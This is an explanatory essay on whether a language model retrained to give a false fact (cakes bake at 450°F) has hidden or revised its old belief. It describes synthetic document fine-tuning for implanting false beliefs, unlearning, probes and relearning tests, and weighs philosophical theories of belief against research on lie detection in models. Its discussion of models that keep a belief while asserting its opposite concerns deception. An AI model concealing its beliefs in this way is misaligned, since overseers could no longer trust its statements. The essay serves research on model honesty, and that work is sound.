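# Whether a retrained neural network must be either concealing a belief or have changed it

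## The question and the three possible answers

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it, and it learns answers to factual questions in the process. An ordinary model will answer 350°F when asked how hot the oven should be for a cake. With enough of the right training, developers can make the same model answer 450°F. The example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply language models take on false facts.

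The model's new answer has three possible explanations. The model may still believe that cakes bake at 350°F but no longer output it. It may have replaced that belief with the new one. Or it may be in some condition that neither description fits. A person who changes her answer has usually either changed her mind or is pretending. Whether the same holds for a network depends partly on experimental results and partly on what a belief is, which is an old question in philosophy.

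### What further training changes

A neural network consists of layers of nodes, and each connection between nodes has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts weights among a model's parameters, the numbers that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Activations are the numbers that the nodes compute for a particular input, so they change with each prompt, while the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

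Neither set of numbers contains an entry for cakes that a researcher could look up. The answer 350°F comes from running the prompt through billions of weights, which also help produce many other answers. Some editing methods try to find the components behind a single fact and change only those. For one such method, Slocum and colleagues write the cake edit as replacing 350F with 450F at the end of a sentence about the best baking temperature.

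Fine-tuning means training a model on additional data after its initial training. It adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text in the new data. The training score depends only on that probability, so two networks can reach the same score through different internal computations.

Two ways of fine-tuning a false claim into a model matter here. Assertion training uses statements or answers that directly express the claim, such as a few thousand exchanges in which someone asks about oven temperatures and is told 450°F. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses many generated documents written as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and implications. A language model then proposes types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic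 papers) and ideas for each type, writes the documents, and critiques and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web documents, because otherwise the retrained model brings up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

The description is long because a false fact would have other consequences if it were true, and a bare assertion doesn't specify them, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law, or whether ovens would wear out sooner if cakes baked at 450°F.

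The difference between the methods can be hard to see in the data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) build two datasets for each false claim, with the same question templates and similar length. To make the first, they instruct a model to answer according to the claim and never acknowledge that it is false, then remove the instruction before training. The second describes a world where the claim is true and what followed from it. Both datasets assert the claim, but only the second gives a context in which it makes sense.

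Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge, such as a private address or a dangerous recipe, from a model without retraining it from scratch. The model should then behave as if it had never been trained on that material.

### Suppression, revision and the state between

Suppression means that the network keeps its old belief but no longer expresses it, in some contexts or in all of them. The network may have a plan to mislead, but it may also have no motive and answer 450°F by something like reflex, while 350°F still guides whatever else it does with cakes. Belief revision means that 450°F has replaced 350°F and now guides the network's inferences and actions as well as what it says. In-between belief is a state in which it is neither quite right to say that the network believes cakes bake at 350°F nor quite right to say that it does not. Some philosophers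 consider this state common in people.

The three states lead to different expectations:

| State | Direct questions | Tasks that depend on the temperature | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 450°F in settings like those of the training; 350°F may surface under an unusual phrasing | 350°F, wherever the suppression does not reach | 350°F returns quickly |
| Belief revision | 450°F under almost any phrasing, with reasons when someone objects | 450°F | The network learns 350°F about as slowly as it would a new fact |
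| In-between belief | Often 450°F, with exceptions that no rule about hiding explains | A mixture, with no clean line between speech and action | A partial head start, or one that appears for some questions only |

This comparison relies mostly on the dependent tasks, since a network can pass a test of direct questions by reciting what it was trained to say. Slocum and colleagues suggest asking the model to write code for a smart oven, or to build a web page with a baking recipe. Less closely related prompts can ask about safety protocols in a commercial bakery's kitchen, or for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. None of these prompts mentions the right temperature for a cake. A model that answers 450°F when asked and then writes 350°F into the oven's code is a good candidate for suppression.

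But suppression can be broad. Suppose the training was so thorough that the model uses 450°F in the code, the recipe and the maintenance estimate, while its old belief survives without affecting any of them. Its behaviour would then match belief revision in every case anyone had checked. (Theories of belief disagree about whether a belief that affects nothing is still a belief.) Conversely, if a model gives up 450°F under pressure, that doesn't show it believed 350°F all along, because people can be argued out of sincere beliefs too.

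Two tools are meant to test what a network believes without relying on its behaviour. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property. To build a probe for truth, they run many true and false statements through the network, record the activations, and fit a rule, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, that separates the two groups. Then they apply the rule to the activations for "cakes bake at 450°F". The probe should still classify the sentence as false if the network is suppressing its old belief, and as true if the belief has changed. A score near the cut-off, or one that changes with the wording, would fit an in-between belief.

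A relearning test trains the model again and measures how fast the lost answer returns. The method comes from work on unlearning, where *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes it as testing whether forgotten content resurfaces after fine-tuning. The new training data can include the old answer, but a stricter design leaves it out, so that anything that comes back must have been in the network already.

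The speed at which a model relearns an answer means little unless it is compared with that of a model never trained on the answer. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that store databases of linked facts. It compares the model under test with one retrained for the purpose, giving both the same further training. For cakes, the equivalent would be a language model whose training text never gave the usual oven temperature. Making one would require filtering a vast body of text and training a new model on the remainder.

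Even with that model, a quick return to 350°F can be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who moved house ten years ago can relearn her old postcode in a moment without believing that she still lives there. Fast relearning is good evidence that a trace of 350°F remains in the weights, but it takes further argument to show that the trace is a belief.

### Unsettled facts and missing facts

Suppose the tests disagree. The oven code uses 450°F, but a probe still classifies 450°F as false. Nobody can then say what the model believes about cakes, and this could be for either of two quite different reasons.

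There may be a fact that the evidence doesn't settle, in which case the question is underdetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of spending $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If you bought some of each, there are four possible combinations, from eight apples and one orange to two apples and four oranges. You bought one particular combination, and the receipt would show which, but you can't work it out from the total alone.

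The question may also be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact of the matter for any evidence to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the millimetre, surveying everyone else's height or finding a better dictionary will not settle whether he is tall, because nothing about him is hidden. The entry says that in such cases there is "incompleteness in the question itself".

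A long run of failures to find an answer does not establish the second condition. Philosophers of science distinguish underdetermination by the evidence available now from underdetermination by all possible evidence, and even in the second case there can still be a fact of the matter. If you lose the receipt and eat the fruit, the contents of the basket may stay unknown forever, but they were still definite. Showing that the cake question is indeterminate requires a positive reason, drawn from the nature of belief or from the way the network works, to think that "believes" has no definite application here.

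People also get this wrong by deciding too early that a question has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can locate a snake's tail by tracing down from the rib cage, though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable. The opposite mistake is to stipulate an answer. A researcher could stipulate that a network believes whatever a truth probe classes as true, and every question about its beliefs would then have an answer. The same entry illustrates the problem with a riddle about whether you have decapitated a two-headed man if you cut off one of his heads. You can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head" and reply yes, but you have then answered a different question that sounds the same. Stipulated definitions of belief may still be useful for running experiments, but they cannot show that the original question had an answer.

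Suppression and belief revision both require a yes-or-no answer to "does the network still believe 350°F?" If the network is in an in-between state, that question has no definite answer, even for a researcher who knows every weight, just as knowing a man's exact height may not settle whether he is tall. The question may also have no definite meaning without a context, and a list of which temperature the network uses for which purpose might be a complete description.

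### What depends on the answer

On a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The accusation that the retrained model lies about cakes therefore depends on what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, apply this definition to a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the output as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense of asserting a falsehood.

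Whether a model that answers by reflex is lying depends on the definition. Cooney and colleagues count a model as lying only if it knows the statement is false in the context where it makes it, whereas some earlier work counts it as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Suppose a cake model answers 450°F by reflex but writes 350°F into oven code. It is lying by the looser standard but not by the stricter one, although it is a clear case of suppression by either. So "the model lied" is a stronger claim than "the old belief survived", and it is false if the old belief is gone.

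*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, treats belief as relative to context. A model M makes a knowing falsehood in stating s only if it believes that s is false given C, the transcript up to that point, written $\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$. The paper concedes that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, but gives several sufficient conditions. One is that the model predicts a training corpus well, where doing so requires internalising the claim. The cake model saw plenty of text with cakes at 350°F in pre-training, then thousands of documents with cakes at 450°F in fine-tuning. It is unclear whether predicting either corpus well requires internalising its claim, because a network might do so by believing the claim or by knowing what such documents tend to contain.

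"The knowledge was removed" has a presupposition of its own, that the knowledge is not merely unexpressed. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, give the usual formal statement of the goal. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of outputs from a model retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearning then looks for

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

the distribution closest to $p^*$ among those that the method can produce, where $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The formula concerns outputs and is silent about the weights. Some of the methods in the survey never touch the weights at all: they add an instruction or a few examples to the prompt, and the outputs move towards $p^*$ while everything the network learned stays where it was.

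Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its expression. They class fine-tuning on deliberately incorrect answers, which closely resembles assertion training, as suppression. A method's aim does not determine its effect, but the distinction matters to people who rely on the result. Data protection law may require strong guarantees that personal information is gone, whereas a developer who wants a chatbot to stop explaining something dangerous may be satisfied if the chatbot never reveals it.

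What a network believes about baking cakes matters because it bears on what the network will do in situations nobody has tested. One objection is that only behaviour matters, since a model that always sets the oven to 450°F will burn the cakes whatever it believes. Cooney and colleagues take a version of this objection seriously: the harm lies in what a model does, so a detector that catches misbehaviour is useful even if it can't reliably detect beliefs. They answer that tests cover only a small part of a model's behaviour. A single dangerous act is hard to tell from a mistake that will not recur, and evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a reason to expect more such acts.

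Knowing how the model was trained does not answer the question either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that after fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents, researchers must check whether it believes the inserted fact by much the same methods they would use on an unaltered model. Cooney and colleagues describe how this makes testing a lie detector circular, because showing that a model is lying requires first showing that it believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection.

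## What different theories of belief say

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Four of their theories imply different conclusions about the cake model, including whether the question "concealed or revised?" must have an answer.

### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalism is the view that believing something means standing in a particular relation to a mental representation of it, an item in the mind with that content. Someone who believes that it will rain and someone who hopes that it will both have a representation of rain to come, but the representation plays a different role in each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend this view in *Against dispositionalism*. They look to cognitive science for the role that makes a representation a belief, and expect to find it in regularities in how people acquire, store and change their beliefs.

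On a representational theory of belief, whether a network retrained to say that cakes bake at 450°F has suppressed or revised its old belief is a fact about what the network contains, even if nobody can discover it. The belief is suppressed if a representation of cakes baking at 350°F still functions as a belief but no longer affects the model's answers. It is revised if that representation has disappeared or stopped functioning as a belief, and one for 450°F has taken over that role.

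Yet there are two possibilities besides concealment and revision. The network might contain both the 350°F and the 450°F representation, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that people can hold contradictory beliefs in separate stores. Or it might contain neither, if the training destroyed the old representation and left only a habit of answering 450°F. A representationalist can therefore hold that the network either believes 350°F or doesn't, and likewise for 450°F, without accepting that it must have either hidden a belief or changed one.

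Philosophers often picture a "belief box" that holds everything the mind believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the picture because it suggests a single store. They argue that the box was originally meant to separate believing from wanting, and that it implies nothing about where or how a mind keeps its beliefs. Beliefs don't have to look like sentences either. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) point out that people recognise faces and the smell of coffee, and suggest that some beliefs have the format of an image or a map. So a researcher who finds no sentence about cakes in the weights, and no one region that holds all the model's facts, has not yet shown that the model lacks beliefs in the representationalist's sense.

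Fading memories are harder to classify as either believed or not believed. Moore and Botterill describe an old university friend called Konstantin. After twenty years you can't recall his name at once, but you could pick it from a list. After another twenty you might need the list and a reminder of some vivid incident. You never notice that you have stopped believing his name is Konstantin. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that such a story leaves out the facts that would settle whether you still believe it. Stored items vary in how many mental systems can use them, how much effort that takes, under how many conditions they are available, and how much they affect behaviour. Access can therefore fade by degrees while the item is still there, and tests of recall and recognition could show which kind of access has failed. If they are right, knowing that a model gives 350°F only under an odd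 phrasing is also not enough to tell whether it still has the belief.

They also suggest that response time could help tell stored beliefs from inferred ones. Someone who believes that there are eight planets has probably not stored the belief that there are fewer than 127, so she should take longer to agree to the second claim. This test is rough because other things also affect speed. Retrieving an old password, for example, may take longer than judging whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been US presidents. The test also works badly for language models, which do roughly the same amount of computation for each word they output. A researcher would need another way to tell whether a model has stored 350°F or works it out from its general knowledge of baking.

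Even if there is a yes-or-no answer about whether a model stores something, there may not be one about whether the model believes it. Schwitzgebel observes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that representationalists also define belief partly by its role, which a representation can fill incompletely. For example, a trace of 350°F might still affect the model's estimate of what a bakery spends on ovens, but have no effect on its answers, recipes or code. The theory has no obvious cut-off for how much the trace must do to count as a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant, for the sake of argument, that there is always a fact about whether someone stands in the belief relation to a representation. Without that assumption, representationalism allows in-between beliefs too.

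### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Dispositionalism holds that believing something is just having certain dispositions. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) proposes a version in which each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. These include dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences and to enter other mental states. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them she has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief.

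Liars are a problem for any theory of this kind because they do not act on their beliefs in the usual way. Schwitzgebel's solution is to excuse some departures from the stereotype. Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge, may not offer any because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. These excuses work because they cover a narrow range of circumstances. If the visitor left or somebody defused the bomb, Joe would behave like anyone else who believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general principle separates good excuses from bad ones, and thinks that telling them apart takes practice. But there have to be limits, since otherwise anyone could defend any claim about what a person believes.

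On a dispositional account, the cake model is suppressing its old belief if it answers 450°F in settings like those of its training and otherwise behaves as a believer in 350°F would. The case for suppression weakens as the model also uses 450°F in recipes, oven code and maintenance estimates. If it had every disposition that goes with 450°F and none that goes with 350°F, no old belief would be left, whatever a researcher found in the weights. A representationalist could still say that the old belief had survived but no longer affected anything the model did.

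Between these extremes, a person has some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lacks others. Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and often, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment, her grading shows the same bias, and she needs more evidence of ability from a black job applicant than from a white one. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

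Schwitzgebel thinks that whether to say Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent depends on why one is asking. A simple yes will do if the question is which side she will take in a debate, but a simple no seems fair if one black student is advising another about taking her class. Neither is right as a careful, general description of her, because her belief is in-between. He compares her to a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. Whether it "is stable" depends on whether you want to borrow it for games or for printing a dissertation, and once you know when it crashes there is nothing more to find out. A cake model that defends 450°F in conversation, writes 350°F into the oven's code and mixes the two in its estimates would also have an in-between belief. For the dispositionalist, it is then indeterminate whether the model has concealed its belief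 or revised it.

Other philosophers give people like Juliet definite beliefs. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that belief governs our thoughtful responses, which are sensitive to evidence and argument, so Juliet believes in equality. Gendler calls the state behind our automatic responses "alief". David Hunter's view favours the belief that Juliet acts on. On Darrell Rowbottom's view she moves back and forth between two beliefs, and on Brie Gertler's she has both at once. Each view can also be applied to the cake model. Juliet's statements are reflective and her reactions automatic, but a model trained on thousands of questions about oven temperatures may answer "450°F" automatically and produce the code by a longer chain of inference. By Zimmerman and Gendler's standard, the code could then be the better guide to the model's belief.

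Zimmerman supports his view by pointing to how people praise and criticise each other for their beliefs. Schwitzgebel tests this on Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work will be shut and drives towards it the next morning anyway. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant or argue with him about the bridge, which suggests he doesn't believe it is open. But Schwitzgebel replies that Ben may well criticise himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. In the same way, people can praise Juliet's grasp of the evidence but not her deep egalitarian convictions, so their reactions are as mixed as the dispositions they are reacting to.

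Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions explain too little. A glass doesn't break from fragility alone; something must hit it, and a disposition to act likewise needs some mental event to set it off. They also cite a card-sorting experiment. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain this by the extra negations in the second group's representation of the task. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a dispositionalist can say the second group was disposed to be slower but can't explain where that disposition came from.

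Moore and Botterill add that cases of in-between belief are of different kinds. They class the case of Konstantin's name as a failure of access. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels sure of a higher power when he hears a sermon but won't defend religion in debate, and they think he holds contradictory beliefs. They think Ben and Juliet each have a conscious belief that conflicts with a different kind of state, one that operates below consciousness. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still steer around obstacles there.

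In a retrained network, these would be three different discoveries. The model might still hold the 350°F belief but rarely access it, it might have two beliefs that guide it in different contexts, or it might believe 450°F while a lower-level habit still makes it write 350°F in code. Its outputs could look the same in all three cases. This is a good reason to investigate causes, but it doesn't refute Schwitzgebel, who can accept that the causes differ and still deny that they settle what the model believes. Moore and Botterill themselves leave open whether an old belief or a mere habit sends Ben towards the bridge.

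### Judging a machine by its surface

Schwitzgebel's more recent article, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, applies his approach to AI. Superficialism about belief is the view that readily observed facts settle what something believes, regardless of deeper facts about its architecture. He compares belief with extraversion. Brain states make some people extraverts, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, even with a very different brain.

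Part of his argument is practical. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan acts, feels and reasons exactly as she does but has a different internal architecture. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what the two share, and that word would be more useful because we care what people will do, feel and infer. He also replies to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that a theory tying belief to human architecture rules out machines or aliens having beliefs before anyone has investigated them.

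His own account includes conscious experience, however, so a system without any could at best be an in-between believer, whatever it did. If the cake model has no experiences, it never fully believed 350°F to begin with. To avoid settling whether AI is conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces belief\* (with an asterisk), which requires only the right behavioural dispositions and whatever cognitive dispositions can be defined in terms of them. A language model might have a belief\* that P if:

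- it consistently outputs P, or text with similar content, when someone asks directly about P;
- it often does so when P is relevant to something else that it is writing;
- it rarely outputs denials of P or professions of ignorance about it, or denials of what plainly follows from P;
- when P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply some further claim Q that matters to its output, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q likelier later;
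- all of this is fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

He deliberately leaves these conditions imprecise, and recommends ascribing a belief\* when the fit is good enough for the purpose at hand. In early 2025 he found that language models often failed to meet them, though models already did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. For example, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded cobalt.

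A cake model that met all five conditions for 450°F would have the belief\* that cakes bake at 450°F and would lack the belief\* that they bake at 350°F. Anyone who claimed it was still concealing 350°F would have to name a circumstance in which it would give that answer. The circumstance need not have occurred, because potential behaviour counts as part of the surface. For example, an unusual prompt that nobody has tried could still reveal an old disposition. Further training, however, changes the network that has the dispositions, so a quick return to 350°F would not show that the model already had the 350°F belief\*.

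### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationism, which owes much to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, attributes beliefs on the basis of a subject's behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use it to ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They describe its usual form as the view that a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to any one belief. Very simple creatures can have such attitudes on this view, even if they are not conscious or intelligent.

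An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires together, so two interpretations can explain the same behavior equally well. One interpretation of the cake model's answer "450°F" is that it believes cakes should be baked at 350°F but wants to output the answer that its training rewarded. Another is that it believes 450°F is correct and wants to answer correctly. If the model writes 350°F into oven code, the first interpretation explains its behavior better. If it writes 450°F, the second does, unless somebody adds to the first that the model also wants its code to agree with its answers.

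Decision theory shows how far such additions can go. Let $s$ be a state of the world, here either "cakes bake best at 350°F" or "cakes bake best at 450°F", and let $a$ be the temperature that the model writes into the code. On the standard account an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is its degree of belief in $s$ and $U(a,s)$ is how much it values the result of doing $a$ if $s$ is the case. Suppose that the model believes 450°F to degree 0.9, and values a correct temperature at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Writing 450°F then scores 0.9 and writing 350°F scores 0.1. Now suppose instead that it believes 450°F only to degree 0.1, but values being right at 9 if 450°F is correct and at 1/9 if 350°F is. Writing 450°F scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and writing 350°F scores 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The scores are the same as before, and similar rescaling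 would match them for any other set of actions, because belief and value enter the formula only as a product. Choices alone cannot separate a model that has changed its mind from one that has kept its old belief and cares far more about the unlikely case.

An interpreter therefore needs another rule for choosing between interpretations. One candidate is the principle of charity, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two versions of it. Davidson holds that interpretation must begin by assuming that the subject mostly believes truths. David Lewis holds that interpreters should ascribe even the errors they would have made themselves with the subject's evidence and training. If a model has read 40,000 documents in which cakes bake at 450°F, Lewis's version supports ascribing that belief to it. Davidson's version favors 350°F, but only slightly,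 since a subject who mostly believes truths can easily be wrong about cakes.

Most people would reject the rescaled interpretation because the desires in it are so strange. That would be reasonable with a person, but it is less clearly so with a model that somebody has just trained to prefer one output, since the training could have produced a strange preference. If two interpretations fit all the model's actual and possible behaviour equally well, and no further rule separated them, there would be no fact about which was correct. If they fit equally well on the few prompts that researchers have tried, that shows only that the evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

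The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same standard without claiming that it defines belief. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing p, whether or not it really believes anything. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers adds that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model. In the cake example, two conversations with one set of weights could then involve two quasi-agents, one that quasi-believes the right temperature is 450°F and one that quasi-believes it is 350°F. Neither need be concealing anything, and neither has revised a belief it held before the retraining, because neither existed then.

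The standard for quasi-belief may be too easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks that philosophers must eventually decide between quasi-belief and belief. Quasi-belief may be enough to predict what the cake model will do, but it is less useful for judging an accusation of concealment, which implies that the model has a belief to conceal.

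It is also uncertain whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key conditions for having internal representations under several philosophical theories of representation. They find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive by both interpretationist and representationalist standards. The suppression interpretation above attributes a desire as well as a belief to the cake model, so it has weak support if models lack stable desires. Explaining the 450°F answer as a reflex would not require such a desire.

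### An argument that there are no beliefs to hide

Eliminativism is the claim that beliefs don't exist, just as witches don't. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue for a conditional form of it in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drawing on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs. They take no position on whether memory works that way.

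Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that "folk psychology", the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want, commits us to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. Discrete beliefs can come and go one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Discrete beliefs can also act separately. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and on the common-sense view there is usually a fact about which.

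Next they describe a kind of network whose information is spread over many connections, whose individual hidden units (nodes between input and output) don't stand for anything recognisable, and whose designers offer it as an account of psychology itself, not of the machinery underneath. Their small example, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its input is a coded proposition and its output is a number, near 1 for true and near 0 for false. They trained it on ten true propositions (such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills") and six false ones (such as "Cats have gills") until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. It then correctly classified two new propositions, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

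Network A clearly stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Many weights and all the hidden units contribute to each answer, and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped cause an output.

They then trained Network B in the same way, with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, such as a diagram with a labelled node for each fact, the new fact would appear as an added node. The weights of Network B differ from those of Network A in many places, and no set of differences corresponds to the fact about fish. Both networks also store "dogs have fur", as could indefinitely many others, but these networks share nothing that a connectionist could describe as that belief. On this account, people who believe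 that dogs have fur are not alike in the way that folk psychology's general laws require.

If human memory works like this, they conclude, nothing in us fits the description of a belief. The cake model would have no beliefs either, so it could have neither concealed nor revised one, and asking which stored belief caused the answer "450°F" would make no sense. This is more radical than saying that the model has an in-between belief, which would be a borderline case in a category that also has clear members.

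Comparing Networks A and B is less like comparing a network before and after fine-tuning than it appears. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B as a new network, so some of its differences from Network A may come from the separate training run rather than the added fact. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so subtracting them from the new weights gives exactly what the training changed. That change may still involve many weights, but a researcher can remove it or apply part of it and observe what happens.

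They also concede that a network might store facts discretely in some undiscovered way. The text in a word processor may be scattered across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase one sentence and leave the rest. They admit that finding such a hidden code in networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics must show that one is likely. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, mentions a very simple distributed network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted. Methods that edit one fact in a language model aim to do the same. If such an edit changed 350°F to 450°F and left everything unrelated alone, it would be evidence that the cake fact was functionally discrete.

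Some critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation that appears when the network processes a proposition. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about them. Probes also read activations, so a probe shows how the model responds when it processes "cakes bake at 450°F", and inferring a standing belief from that response requires a further argument. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the dispositions for different propositions are inseparable in a network like theirs, so nobody can say that one was active in Clouseau's inference while another was idle.

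Egan disputes the inference from "no discrete part represents the proposition" to "the representation plays no causal role". The inference works only if causes must be discrete parts, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that they must. A representation spread over many units can still have effects. Even if such a representation did not appear in the laws of network theory, she adds, it could still be a cause at a higher level of description. Geneticists rightly say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the complicated chemical structure that realises the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. If she is right, a belief that cakes bake at 350°F could be real, and could survive or disappear, without occupying any identifiable set of weights.

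The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails when another belief would have led to the same action. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, but would have remembered the closed hotel without it. The train belief was the cause, yet it fails Clark's test. The same problem could affect experiments on the cake model. If removing a component leaves the answer at 450°F, that component may have played no part in the answer, or another may have taken over.

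In the same paper Stich gives up part of his earlier position. Showing that common sense is wrong about beliefs doesn't show that there are none, because people can be badly wrong about things that exist. To conclude that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist also needs a theory of what a word refers to when the theory behind it is seriously mistaken. Stich no longer thinks there is a correct theory of reference for such cases, and he suspects that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. He also notes that the original argument doesn't affect Dennett's view, on which no discovery about inner mechanisms could show that a creature that behaves in the right way lacks beliefs.

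Ramsey and colleagues' argument covers only networks offered as theories of psychology. The cake model is a language model, not a theory of anyone's mind. Its weights may support a more orderly organisation at a higher level, with something like separate beliefs in it, but only research on the model can settle whether they do.

### What would count as a belief inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a standard for such research. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from outside work badly on language models. You can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one to bet a dollar on, but a language model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care. Their standard has four conditions for counting an internal representation of truth, such as one that a probe is claimed to find, as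 belief-like. A representation can satisfy each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that, on settled topics where the model ought to know the answer, most of the statements the representation marks as true are true. Not every belief has to be true, so the model could still believe the 450°F claim. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, but rejected this standard as harder to test and less useful for explaining a model's success. They say it might suit models trained on specially made data, which synthetic document fine-tuning provides.

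Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with logic and probability, at least approximately. If it marks "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, it should mark the negation as false, give a paraphrase the same score, and score the sentence consistently when "and" joins it to another. Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, so a probe fitted on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about cakes. If a model instead tracked truth in a different way for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

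The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. In the paper's example, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Suppose a researcher alters its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. A similar test for the cake model would make "cakes bake at 350°F" register as false and check whether the oven code changed. The condition is hard to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. True beliefs help a model trying to deceive as much as one trying to inform.

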